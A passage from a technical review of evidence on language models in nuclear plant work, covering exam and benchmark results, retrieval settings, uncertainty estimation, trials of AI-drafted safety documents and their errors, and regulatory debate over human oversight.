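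Some tests added retrieval from seven handbook volumes. Instead of comparing vectors, the software used BM25, a formula that scores a passage D by the words it shares with the question:

score(D) = Σ IDF(q) × (k₁ + 1) f(q, D) / (f(q, D) + K(D)).

Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word q occurs in passage D, IDF(q) is larger for rare words, k₁ is a constant, and K(D) grows with the passage's length. The four highest-scoring passages, up to 7,000 characters in all, went into the prompt before the question. Anyone with the same handbooks can reproduce the ranking exactly, which is harder with an embedding model that its maker may update.

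| Model | Retrieval passages | Correct answers | Papers passed (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | 51.94% | 0 |
| Untuned | Fixed length | 62.27% | 0 |
| Untuned | Whole sections | 64.56% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 75.61% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed length | 79.77% | 8 |
| Fine-tuned | Whole sections | 77.62% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages in the training prompts | Fixed length | 77.47% | 5 |
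| Fine-tuned with passages in the training prompts | Whole sections | 75.47% | 4 |

Fine-tuning helped most, adding 23.7 percentage points without retrieval. Fixed-length retrieval added 10.3 points to the untuned model but only 4.2 to the tuned one, presumably because the tuned model had already learned much of what the handbooks contain.

The improvement was confined to text-only questions. The best version raised the score on these 561 questions from 47.24% to 82.53%. On the 136 questions with a figure, it scored 68.38%, slightly below the untuned model's 71.32%. The training had left the model's image-processing part unchanged, and retrieval supplied only text. With so few figure questions, the small drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Plant engineers rely heavily on piping diagrams, so they should test a tuned model on drawings separately.

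### Questions the model may have seen

A model can score well on a question because it has memorised the answer. The risk is high here because the NRC took 40 of the 50 questions in each paper directly from the question bank, adapted another five from it and wrote only five new ones.

Hwang and colleagues stripped punctuation, spaces and capital letters from every question, then deleted the 711 bank questions whose remaining text matched a question in the test papers. This method would miss a question that the NRC had reworded, or one whose formatting differed between the two sources. Of the 697 scored questions, 124 had no exact match in the bank, so the researchers checked how many three-character sequences those shared with each question in the training set. On a scale where 1 means identical, 62 scored above 0.90 against at least one training question, and another 31 scored between 0.75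 and 0.90. Some of these pairs were nearly the same question, and others differed in substance.

Leaving out all 93 raised the best score only from 79.77% to 79.80%, and the number of passes from eight to nine. This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison covered just the 124 unmatched questions. Exact copies of the other 573 had been removed from the training set, but close variants may have remained. The papers may also have been in Gemma's original training data, since the NRC publishes them, though its score of 52% before tuning suggests it had not memorised many.

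### How much a score near the pass mark can tell

The best version answered 556 of 697 questions correctly, just under 80%. Another set of similar questions would have given a slightly different score. The 95% Wilson interval estimates the range of underlying success rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 556/697 = 0.7977, n = 697 and z = 1.96, the numerator is 0.8005 ± 0.0300 and the denominator is 1.0055, so the interval runs from about 76.6% to 82.6%. This range includes the 80% pass mark, so we cannot tell from the test whether the model's underlying rate is above or below it. The model would have needed at least 579 correct answers, or 83.1%, for the whole interval to lie above 80%.

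The true uncertainty is probably wider. The formula assumes the questions are independent, but some recur between papers, and the 573 questions with exact matches in the bank include only 472 different texts. Hwang and colleagues also trained each version only once. Another run with a different random starting point might have changed the score by two or three points.

Eight passes in 14 papers is the result expected of a candidate right at the pass mark. Someone with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would pass a 50-question paper about 58% of the time, and someone with a 90% chance would pass about 99% of the time. The study's main result is the number of passes, because the NRC judged people one paper at a time. That makes sense for licensing a person, but it discards information when measuring a model. On one 2017 paper, the best version answered 39 of 49 questions correctly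 and failed by one question, which counts the same as a score of 20. The pooled score better shows how often the model is wrong, which is about one answer in five.

### Why the retrieval settings did not carry over

Hwang and colleagues split the handbooks into passages in two ways. One method used fixed lengths of 1,000 characters, with each passage repeating the last 200 characters of the one before. The other split the text at the handbooks' headings, so each passage held a whole section and averaged about 1,435 characters. Compared with fixed lengths, whole sections raised the untuned model's score by 2.3 points but lowered the tuned model's by 2.2 points.

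The researchers' explanation is that the untuned model needed the retrieved text to give a complete account of an unfamiliar subject, while the tuned model already had the general picture and lacked only a particular number or relation. Overlapping passages repeat many facts, so the needed one is more likely to reach the prompt. No experiment in the study tests this explanation, and differences of about two points could also be due to chance, since each tuned model was trained only once. The difference was in the same direction for both reactor types when the researchers compared the untuned model with the ordinary tuned one.

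Even if the reversal is partly due to chance, a licensee should not keep retrieval settings chosen with one model when it switches to a successor. The model, the document store and the method of dividing documents work as one system, so the licensee should test again after changing any of them.

Two versions of the model that had retrieved passages in their prompts during both training and testing scored 2.2 to 2.3 points lower than the versions trained on questions alone. One possible reason is that Gemini wrote its explanations from one set of passages while Gemma's training prompts contained another. Gemma would then have learned to state facts that the passages in its prompts did not support, which would be a serious fault in a drafting tool. The researchers suggest measuring the overlap between the two sets but have not yet done so.

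On the 2015 paper for boiling water reactors, the best version scored 68%, 11.3 points below its average for that reactor type, while the untuned model was only 3.7 points below its own. Hwang and colleagues infer that the training questions neglected some of the paper's topics, though a shortfall on one paper out of 14 could also be chance. In either case, they are right to recommend checking which topics a tuned model's training material covers before using it, because its answers may not reveal a gap.

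### What the examination leaves out

The examination did not cover any particular site's rules, technical specifications or emergency procedures. The NRC tests those in a separate written examination for each site and in a practical operating test. Passing every fundamentals paper would therefore not show whether a model knew a rule such as the 72-hour limit on a failed pump.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a person. A trainee who understands heat transfer well enough to pass can probably read a gauge and notice when a number makes no sense, but nobody has shown that those abilities go together in a language model. The four-option format also leaves much of what matters in plant work untested. The scoring ignored the reasoning behind each answer, and the study did not measure hallucination or whether the model used the passages it received.

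Hwang and colleagues recommend the model only as an assistant to a licensed operator, who keeps the authority to decide, but they did not test it in that role. They do not claim that it passes the NRC examination. NRC grants supported Alam's work, though the paper does not represent the NRC's position.

The score could count as software verification only if the licensee's specification for the tool required 80% on this examination. That requirement would be easy to check but of little use, because no plant job consists of four-option questions. In Idaho's terms, the result is validation during development, for a task close to basic engineering knowledge. A few smaller parts of the study are closer to verification. The training software confirmed that it had parameters to adjust, and would have stopped if the first few training steps had shown no learning. The finished model also gives the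 same answer to the same prompt every time, so an inspector could repeat the whole test.

### Question sets for nuclear engineering

The first widely cited set for this field (check) came from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

In *NuclearQA*, Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues (2023) argued that many existing tests contained questions a model could answer without properly understanding the subject. Experts wrote the 100 questions in their set, which required a mix of short and long answers. People graded the answers on a five-step scale from correct to nonsensical, which allowed for partly right answers but made each new test slow and expensive.

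Los Alamos National Laboratory built a larger successor that software can mark. Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026), in *NuclearQAv2*, assembled 1,239 questions from a single introductory textbook:

- 750 true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, some by experts and some by a language model;
- 206 calculations from the textbook's exercises, where an answer within 15% of the expected value counts as correct;
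- 283 questions with an answer of a few words, all by a language model.

The model that wrote questions was Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta, and people then removed unclear ones. A second language model marked the short answers. Each of the nine models under test took the whole set three times, with these average scores:

| Model | True or false | Calculations | Short answers | Overall |
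|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9% | 72.3% | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 66.5% | 82.3% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 79.2% | 74.1% | 79.3% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 67.0% | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7% | 47.1% | 48.7% | 62.4% |
| Nova Pro | 57.0% | 58.4% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
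| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 3.1% | 51.6% | 35.5% |

The top four models are too close to rank. With 1,239 questions, a score near 79% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. The study's standard errors are much smaller, but they reflect only how much a model's score varied when it answered the same questions again.

Nemotron-3 and gpt-oss-120B did as well as OpenAI's hosted models. This is useful for plants that keep their data on site, because a company can run both on its own servers. Both are far larger than the local models of three to four billion parameters that Idaho tried on licence documents. The smallest models in the table did much worse.

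Yuchi and colleagues conclude that calculation remains considerably harder than factual recall. That is true of most of the models, but gpt-oss-120B did equally well on both. The models were prompted for a number without any reasoning, which puts those that need to write out their steps at a disadvantage.

Some of the scores probably measure more than nuclear knowledge. Mistral 7B scored 38.3% on true-or-false questions, where guessing would give about 50%, most likely because it often failed to give its answer in the required format. The published settings for the calculations end the output at the first full stop, which could cut a decimal answer short. The marking model's instructions contain the two answers but not the question, and they call for some shared wording, so a correct synonym might be marked wrong.

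The four best models scored between 79% and 81% on true-or-false questions. The similar scores may mean that the models share gaps in knowledge, or that some of the expected answers are wrong. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the older model that wrote the questions may have limited quality, but they give no error rate for the expected answers. Until someone checks a sample of those answers by hand, a score of 80% does not establish a failure rate of 20%.

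NuclearQAv2 is a benchmark in Idaho's sense, and its scores are weak evidence of whether a particular plant tool meets its specification. A licensee could still use a fixed set of questions by recording every answer when it accepts a tool, running the set again after each update, and investigating any changes. This would be one part of the automated requalification in Boring and colleagues' framework. The questions would have to come from the plant's own work, since textbooks don't contain technical specifications.

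### Missing scores

Idaho National Laboratory and Atomic Canyon, a company that sells AI tools to nuclear plants, announced a benchmark closer to that work in September 2025. It would test both language models and retrieval from public nuclear documents, according to Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025). The company promised to release the data, scoring criteria and software under open licences, and allowed six months to prepare the data and tasks and write a technical summary. That period ended in March 2026, and neither partner appears to have published the benchmark or any scores since.

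Atomic Canyon has an interest in the outcome because its own products would be among those tested. Its chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told Latitude Media that the company approached Idaho because it wanted a neutral third party. Open data would be a stronger protection because competitors and regulators could check the questions.

The newest commercial models also appear to have no published scores on nuclear questions. GPT-5.4 is the most recent OpenAI model in the Los Alamos table, and several companies have since released newer models. These may well be more capable in general, but general ability is not a measure of how often a model misstates a plant's limits.

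*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier one-day workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In May 2025, 14 teams there tried ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other commercial models on research problems. The teams found the models useful for surveying literature and planning work, but none obtained code that was ready for use, and some received wrong parameter values or incorrect citations. One team worked on raising the power of a pressurised water reactor. The model outlined how to link the necessary simulations but could not produce working input files for them.

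The teams had different tasks and no common scoring, so the workshop gives no error rate. Because the experts chose and refined the prompts, the results also partly reflect their skill. The workshop is a record of early experience with models that are now old, and it could not serve as verification of any tool.

### Evidence from inside a model

Question sets test a model's answers without examining how it produces them. Lee, who also worked on the examination study, tried to find out which parts of a model change when it learns about reactors. Lee argues that a language model might come closer to the traceability that nuclear quality rules require if an engineer could trace a statement to identifiable parts of the network.

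The experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a model with about one billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote 1,304 questions and answers from public documents on boiling water reactors, of which four-fifths served for training and the rest for testing. Lee then looked at the neurons in the last processing layer. A neuron here is a small computing unit, and its activation is the number it puts out for a given input. For each one, Lee calculated

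Δ = average activation after tuning − average activation before tuning

and picked the six with the largest changes. Five had become more active and one less. Setting a neuron's output to zero, or "silencing" it, then showed how much the answers depended on it.

Lee scored the answers with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of word sequences, up to four words long, that an answer shares with a reference answer. Tuning raised the average score from 0.027 to 0.150, and silencing all six neurons lowered it to 0.139. The drop was statistically significant but cancelled only about 9% of the gain from tuning, so most of what the model learned must lie elsewhere. Lee reports no comparison with six randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear whether these six matter more than others.

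Some of the gain may be stylistic. The tuned model's answers averaged 23 words, against 71 before tuning, and BLEU penalises extra words that the reference lacks. But the untuned model also made real mistakes, such as expanding BWR to "Bushel-Wall Reactor".

BLEU is also a poor measure of safety. If the reference answer is "the crew must restore the pump to service within 72 hours" and the model writes "24 hours" instead, ten of the 11 words match, as do eight of ten pairs, seven of nine triples and six of eight sequences of four. The BLEU score is the fourth root of the product of those fractions, about 0.81. This wrong answer would score more than five times the tuned model's average. Lee acknowledges that BLEU does not measure factual accuracy and treats it as a measure of clarity.

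Lee assigns functions to some of the neurons based on individual answers. For example, Lee calls number 176 a "procedural logic neuron" because silencing it produced nonsense in reply to a question about when to move from emergency procedures to severe accident guidelines. One such answer justifies further investigation, but it is far from proof that the neuron has that function throughout the model.

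Lee suggests recording normal activation patterns when a licensee qualifies a model, then watching for deviations while the model is in use. This would not count as software verification today, because nobody can write a requirement for what neuron 176 should do. It is also not needed to detect a changed model, because comparing checksums of the installed and approved files is simpler. Activation patterns might help to flag unfamiliar questions, but the study did not test this use.

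### Estimating uncertainty in an answer

Another approach is to estimate the uncertainty of each model answer and send the doubtful ones to a person. Idaho's *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) presents methods for doing this, with examples from nuclear questions. It treats uncertainty as supporting information that cannot by itself establish whether an answer is suitable.

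Two methods are common in the wider field. Software can read the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it chose, or it can ask the same question many times and measure how far the answers agree. If the answers fall into groups with the same meaning, and group i has a share pᵢ of them, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread out. Suppose a model answers the question about the failed pump ten times. If it gives 72 hours every time, H = 0. If it gives 72 hours five times and 24 hours five times, H is about 0.69, using natural logarithms, and an engineer should look up the limit. This method requires some randomness in the choice of tokens. A model set to give the same answer every time, as in the examination study, is easier to inspect, but the entropy of its answers is always zero.

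The main weakness of checking whether repeated answers agree is that a model can make the same mistake every time. A model that has learned the common 72-hour limit may give it ten times out of ten for a plant whose licence allows only 24 hours. The Idaho paper makes the general point that a model can be very certain of an inaccurate answer. Retrieval does not remove the problem, because ten answers based on the same outdated page will also agree.

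An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration on textbook questions may not hold for condition reports, so a plant would have to measure it on its own material. Hwang and colleagues list calibration as work still to do for their model.

Uncertainty estimation is a possible safeguard for a tool in use, but it cannot verify the tool. The licensee would have to verify the estimation software, which is feasible because its output can be checked against known correct results for the formula. The licensee would then have to find out how many wrong answers pass the uncertainty screen, since these are the confident, well-written answers that a reviewer is also most likely to miss.

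## Trials of report and licence drafting

In February and March 2026, US government laboratories and their partners reported two trials in which language models wrote parts of a reactor's safety documents. Both trials concerned the same high-temperature gas reactor, which exists only as a generic design by the National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC), a Department of Energy programme at Idaho National Laboratory. Because the reactor is hypothetical, no regulator had to make a decision based on either draft.

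### The Everstar demonstration

A developer can test a new reactor under the U.S. Department of Energy's authorisation, which rests on a "documented safety analysis", but needs an NRC licence for the commercial version. It then has to present much of the same material again in the NRC's format. The Department's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) describes a test of whether software could do this conversion. Gordian, a tool from Everstar that runs on Microsoft's cloud, took the preliminary safety analysis for a gas reactor and produced 208 pages in the style of an NRC application in one day. The Department says the same task typically takes a team four to six weeks.

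The 208 pages were chapter 5 of an application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Gordian used three documents written by specialists: the preliminary analysis, the safety analysis for the whole Idaho site, and the analysis for a test facility there called DOME. It could also search the NRC's public documents and federal regulations.

The Department says "an expert" evaluated the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. It does not name the expert or the expert's employer, or say how many statements the expert traced to a source. The Department's page praises the draft's "quality, rigor, and depth", but a spokesperson told Nuclear News that the reviewer considered it what one would expect of a "Revision 0" document, meaning a first issue that later revisions correct and complete.

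The Department did not publish an error count, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate. The spokesperson did say that Gordian had trouble telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. If operators normally keep the coolant between 700 and 750 °C and the safety analysis allows no more than 850 °C, a draft that gives 750 °C as the safety limit would restrict the plant for no reason, while one that gives 850 °C as the top of the normal range would remove the whole margin. Both numbers appear in the sources, so a reviewer who checks only that each number has a source would miss either error.

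The comparison of one day with four to six weeks is also weaker than it looks. No team wrote the same chapter by hand for comparison. Before the run, experts wrote "skill modules", sets of instructions for each step of the drafting, and afterwards an expert reviewed the result, but the Department gives no hours for either job. The working time that a tool saves on one document is

saving = (H + Cₕ) − (S/n + G + Cₘ),

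where H is the time to write the document by hand, Cₕ the time to check and correct that version, S the set-up time spread over n documents, G the people's time during generation, and Cₘ the time to check and correct the model's version. The demonstration supplies an upper bound for G and a rough figure for H.

The Department plans to add a "reviewing agent" to compare drafts with NRC guidance, and a rubric to give Gordian's performance a "confidence grade". It has not said what the grade would measure. A grade of 95% could mean that the draft covers 95% of the topics in the guidance, or that the sources support 95% of its statements. On the second reading, if the 208-page draft had 20 checkable statements per page, it would contain 208 unsupported statements, an average of one per page. Someone would have to count errors in a sample of drafts before a licensee could use any grade to judge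 how much checking remains. A planned pilot with approved safety analyses from willing organisations would give Gordian more complete sources and could provide such a sample.

It is unclear whether the NRC took part. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the agency among the collaborators, but the Department's page does not.

### Idaho's trial of a Microsoft tool

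*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on actual drafting errors. The Idaho team used an unfinished Microsoft product, the Generative AI for Permitting Solution Accelerator, to write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for the gas reactor inside DOME. Rules for the government's cloud limited them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 that Microsoft was due to retire from its cloud about a month after the report came out.

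The team also gave the prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures, to two newer chatbots. They scored the three versions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
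| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a test pressure of 10 psig. Both chatbots reported this limit correctly. The Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, nearly double, and no source document supported that figure. Under the draft's limit, a building that leaked at 9,000 would pass the test even though it exceeded the design limit.

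The newer models clearly did better in this comparison, but it covers only one section, and the report does not identify the scorers or state whether they knew which tool wrote each text. Top-scoring text could also contain apparent inconsistencies. Claude's description of the reactor shutdown system refers to "2-out-of-4" voting, in which any two of four channels can trigger a shutdown, but then describes three channels in separate racks. The fourth channel may be elsewhere, or the hypothetical design itself may contain the mismatch. An engineer would still have to check, and the report presents the passage as an example of good work without mentioning the discrepancy.

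Nuclear safety analysts then read the Microsoft tool's whole chapter. They found that it included boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other types of reactor. One analyst objected to a power of 600 megawatts; DOME is designed for reactors of at most 20 megawatts. The text repeated itself and defined the same acronyms several times. It also contained leftover instructions and fragments of exchanges between the tool's AI agents, because a length limit had cut some exchanges off.

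The analysts nevertheless considered the chapter a usable starting point and estimated that it could save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand, but nobody timed either method. Sinha Roy and colleagues call the saving "expected" in their summary but "demonstrated" later in the same report. The Department's announcement cites an unnamed NRIC study for possible savings of up to 50% in both writing time and regulatory review, whereas the analysts' estimate covered only the writing.

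### How errors enter a draft

A drafting system works through a series of steps, and each can introduce its own kind of error.

If the document store holds an outdated revision, a draft may quote it correctly and still give the wrong limit. The Idaho team connected the Microsoft tool to NRIC's project database, which is meant to be the single reference for the design. This reduces the risk of conflicting copies if engineers keep the database up to date.

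**Retrieval.** When the software splits documents into passages, or "chunks", a limit can end up in one chunk with its condition in the next. "Leakage below 5,500 cubic centimetres per second" is useless without the test pressure. The Idaho team started from chunks of 1,200 tokens, each sharing 180 tokens with its neighbour, and changed one setting at a time:

- With no overlap between chunks, the draft tended not to reach the structures late in the outline.
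- With chunks of 2,400 tokens, it repeated the section on the reactor building almost word for word.
- With a minimum relevance score of 20% instead of 80%, it added plausible features of nuclear plants in general that the sources did not clearly support.
- With a minimum of 100%, it lost real details, including the wind and snow loads.

The team generated only one sample for most settings, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The embedding model caused a more definite loss because it could not process tables or images. Safety documents often put limits in tables and the conditions in footnotes.

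**Section template.** The template sets out what each section must contain. When the sources have nothing on a required topic, a model may fill the space from its training, which probably explains the 600 megawatts. If the template requires citations, the model can likewise invent a reference, with a correctly formatted number for a document that doesn't exist. Everstar's skill modules are meant to prevent this by allowing only statements with a citation. Software can confirm that the cited document exists, but someone has to read the passage to know whether it supports the sentence.

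**Calculation tools.** Gordian can use physics and engineering software, and the Department says its final output is "computed and verified, not inferred". Such software prevents arithmetic mistakes if the model gives it the right inputs and copies the result correctly. The model can still get the units wrong. For example, "psig" means pressure measured relative to the surrounding air, while "psia" means absolute pressure. If the model writes "10 psia" instead of "10 psig" for a leak test, the test will take place in a partial vacuum. A search for wrong numbers would miss this error because the number is unchanged.

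Gordian lists information that is missing or inconsistent in its sources, which the Department regards as one of its strengths. However, an engineer who sees a long list may assume that everything else is complete and overlook a gap that the tool missed. Everstar could measure how often the tool misses gaps by deleting known facts from the sources and counting how many it lists as missing. In Idaho, one retrieval setting made the Microsoft tool insert notes such as "Dimensions to be confirmed". Such notes are better than invented dimensions in a safety document, although the team treated them as a loss of quality.

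Human editors can also introduce errors, for example by changing "shall" to "should" or by correcting a value in one section but not another. The Microsoft tool writes each section separately, and its whole-document check was not working during the trial. Experiments on human checking can show how many errors editors catch.

### Maintenance text for circulating water systems

Idaho National Laboratory (2024) has also worked on shorter texts that maintenance staff read every day. The laboratory and the plant owner PSEG Nuclear used circulating water systems at two plant sites as their test case. These systems carry cooling water to the condenser, which turns turbine steam back into water. They are not normally safety equipment, but a fault can force the plant to cut power or shut down.

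Idaho National Laboratory's VIPER software presents predictions about equipment and recommends maintenance. A poster from the laboratory shows how a language model could answer technicians' questions in this kind of work. The system retrieves passages from manuals and work orders. A separate "fact evaluator" grades each answer for accuracy, and the technician sees the grade beside the source passage. In the poster's example, a model without retrieval wrongly expands "CWS" as Central Weather Service.

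Anyone at a plant would spot that mistake. But if the plant also had a chilled water system, the model could expand "CWS" to that, and a technician might open the wrong valve. Showing the passage beside the answer helps only if the technician reads it, and a busy technician may skip it when the answer has a high grade. As with an uncertainty screen, the laboratory would need to know how many false answers pass. Hwang and colleagues cite a later Idaho report, by Agarwal (2025), on generating accurate technical text for the same systems.

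### Britain's draft rules on AI in safety cases

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR starts review of Safety Assessment Principles* (2025) says that ONR was rewriting its own principles, and that one phase of the work was "AI-enhanced drafting" with human oversight. British press coverage in September 2025 could have led readers to conclude that the regulator was instead considering whether to accept safety assessments drafted with AI. Salisbury CND's *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025), a campaign group's summary of an article in New Civil Engineer, describes the review that way.

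The rewrite also affects dutyholders. The consultation draft, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), covers safety cases that AI has helped to write. Under the draft, the owner of such a case should oversee the AI-generated parts well enough to be sure they are fit for purpose. If AI has had a substantial influence on the content or analysis, the case should state this. ONR does not define "substantial", but a chapter written like Gordian's would surely qualify. ONR planned to publish the final principles in summer 2026, but the consultation draft appears to be the latest version.

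These expectations are guidance, but the draft uses stronger language for its fundamental principles, one of which is that dutyholders "must demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards". The main dispute about AI drafting is whether a dutyholder can demonstrate this with a document it did not write.

### Whether people learn a plant's risks by writing about them

In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the companies selling drafting tools misunderstand what licensing is for. A licensee has to work out what can go wrong at its plant, compare ways to prevent it and explain why the chosen design is safe. The documents record that reasoning, and producing them is a way to make sure that the people responsible for the risks understand and control them. A tool that supplies the text without the reasoning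 would defeat that purpose. Guerra and Khlaaf quote the existing edition of ONR's principle on understanding hazards, which calls for "a comprehensive and systematic process of safety assessment". The 2026 draft asks instead for a "suitable and sufficient" assessment, which puts a little less weight on the process.

Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that review can make up for the loss. They think that, because of automation bias, checking a convincing draft carefully enough would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a 2025 NASA review by Graydon and Lehman, which found no substantiated evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments, and no studies of what such automation costs or how it affects the people who supervise it.

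Some of their supporting evidence is weaker. They point out that GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50% on a test of factual questions, but that test measured recall, while drafting tools work from retrieved documents. They contrast such scores with the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems, but the share of questions answered correctly and the reliability of equipment are different quantities. The study they cite as evidence of lost time, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%, concerned software work in early 2025.

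Supporters of the tools reply that people stay in charge. The U.S. Department of Energy describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", and its spokesperson told Nuclear News that the department wants AI to write first drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho, told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets a writer "between 70 and 90% of the way there", and that the expert must examine the result and is ultimately responsible for it. World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint*, an industry article, acknowledges that models can make mistakes but says that people can too.

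Neither trial counted mistakes by both people and models in comparable documents, so the last reply lacks the evidence that would make it persuasive. People and models also make different kinds of mistakes. For example, an engineer who has worked on a 20-megawatt reactor for a year is unlikely to describe it as a 600-megawatt one.

The Everstar demonstration is a fairly easy case for the Department on the question of understanding, because specialists had already written the safety analysis and Gordian only had to convert it. The thinking that Guerra and Khlaaf want to protect was largely done. Their objection has more force when a model writes the first analysis of a new design. But even conversion required judgement about which numbers were safety limits, and the Department says the tool fell short there.

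The Idaho trial followed the Department's formula less closely. Experts validated the chapter but did not help write the prompts, and Sinha Roy and colleagues believe this contributed to the chapter's faults. The report also presents it as an advantage that a team without nuclear safety specialists produced the draft. Guerra and Khlaaf see this as the danger. A team that cannot recognise a wrong leak rate can now produce a chapter containing one, and the reviewer may be the first person able to notice the error.

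Nobody has published the numbers needed to test the claim that checking takes longer than writing, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose the team that usually needs four to six weeks has three members, each working 40 hours a week. They would spend 480 to 720 hours on 208 pages, or about 2.3 to 3.5 hours per page. Ignoring set-up, Gordian would save time if its draft needed less than that much extra checking and correcting per page compared with a human draft. A reviewer could probably trace a page of description to its sources well within that time. A page of limits with conditions and calculations might take longer, and errors on such pages do the most harm.

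Saving hours would not show whether the licensee still understood its plant. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a chemist at the University of Wyoming who is developing an AI tool for simulations of nuclear fuel, told Cowboy State Daily that she would not want students still learning the work to use AI, because they need to see what the process looks like. Her tool does a different job from Gordian, but plants face the same problem with new engineers, who learn to review safety documents partly by writing them. Bloomfield, a specialist in safety cases, has proposed a way for organisations to show that they have the necessary understanding.

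A laboratory could test the dispute. One group of engineers would write a chapter by hand, and another would edit a model's draft of it containing a known number of deliberate errors. The laboratory would record all the hours each group spent, count the errors left in both versions, and then question both groups about the plant without letting them see the text.

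## Trials of technical review

A reviewer must check whether a document's statements are true and whether the plant it describes meets the rules. Much of this work is looking up facts in other documents, and most trials so far have tested models on this. There is much less evidence on whether a model can notice that a design or analysis is wrong.

### Looking up facts about Farley

In their September 2025 report on technical specifications, Mapes and colleagues tested whether models could answer the questions that come up when an engineer prepares an application to raise a plant's power. They took one sentence from the Farley plant's application, which states that a spray system keeps the pressure inside the containment, the building around the reactor, below its design pressure of 54 psig in two types of accident. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, had to recover the facts in that sentence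 from about 7,000 pages of other licence documents. They told it to say "I don't know" when unsure and to invent nothing.

Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, an earlier conference paper on the same work, describe five failures:

- Asked for the containment's peak design pressure, the model said 55 psig. The software had retrieved the standard bases for plants of Farley's type, where 55 appears in square brackets, probably as a placeholder for each plant's own figure.
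- Given only the words "peak design pressure containment", the model correctly said 54 psig but cited a table that does not contain the figure.
- Asked whether the spray system limits the pressure, the model answered correctly from its training because the retrieved text was irrelevant. The answer therefore had no source.
- In another answer, the model expanded MSLB as "minor stationary leak". The letters stand for main steam line break, the rupture of a large pipe.
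- Asked outright what MSLB means, the model said it did not know.

The 55 psig answer would probably be the hardest for a reviewer to catch. It is only one unit off and does appear on its source page, so the reviewer would have to notice that the page describes a standard plant instead of Farley. The conference paper also counts the refusal as a failure, but a refusal does the least harm because the engineer then goes back to the documents.

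The researchers reworded their questions to provoke different failures, so these examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

Another experiment tested finding the right page separately from reading it. The team blanked out a design temperature and a design pressure in the application for the Byron and Braidwood plants. They gave the models either 14 pages that a person had chosen or ten that an embedding model had picked from 10,530. Both sets contained the answer. AiVA, the laboratory's own assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, filled in both values correctly from either set, but it failed when a simple word-matching search replaced the embedding model. The small local models failed in every combination. This result is a concern for plants that must keep their models on site, but it comes from a single task.

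A broader test used 450 questions, which a language model wrote from three facts on each of the Farley application's 150 pages. Llama 3.3 70B then graded other models' answers from 0 to 100 by how close they came to the original fact. AiVA averaged 58.7 without retrieval, and 52.7 or 46.3 with it, depending on the search method. A three-billion-parameter Llama model improved with retrieval, from 32.9 to 43.9 or 41.3. Irrelevant pages may have interfered with AiVA's use of what it had already learned. The averages measure closeness rather than the percentage of correct answers, so an answer of 55 psig might score highly when the correct figure is 54.

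The report's summary also mentions accuracies "as high as 100%" for the most advanced models. That figure comes from a February 2025 test in which the team asked five systems based on OpenAI models six questions about containment design pressure. The "deep research" systems spent about eight minutes on each question.

| Plant | Correct (psig) | o1-pro | AiVA | o3-mini-high | o1-pro deep research | o3-mini-high deep research |
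|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee 1, 2 and 3 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| Braidwood 1 and 2 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 53 | 50 | 50 |
| Farley 1 and 2 | 54 | 50 | 54 | 54 | 50 | 54 |
| Catawba 1 and 2 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Millstone 2 | 54 | 50 | 50 | 53 | 54 | 54 |
| Millstone 3 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 39 | 42 | 45 |
| **Correct answers** | | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

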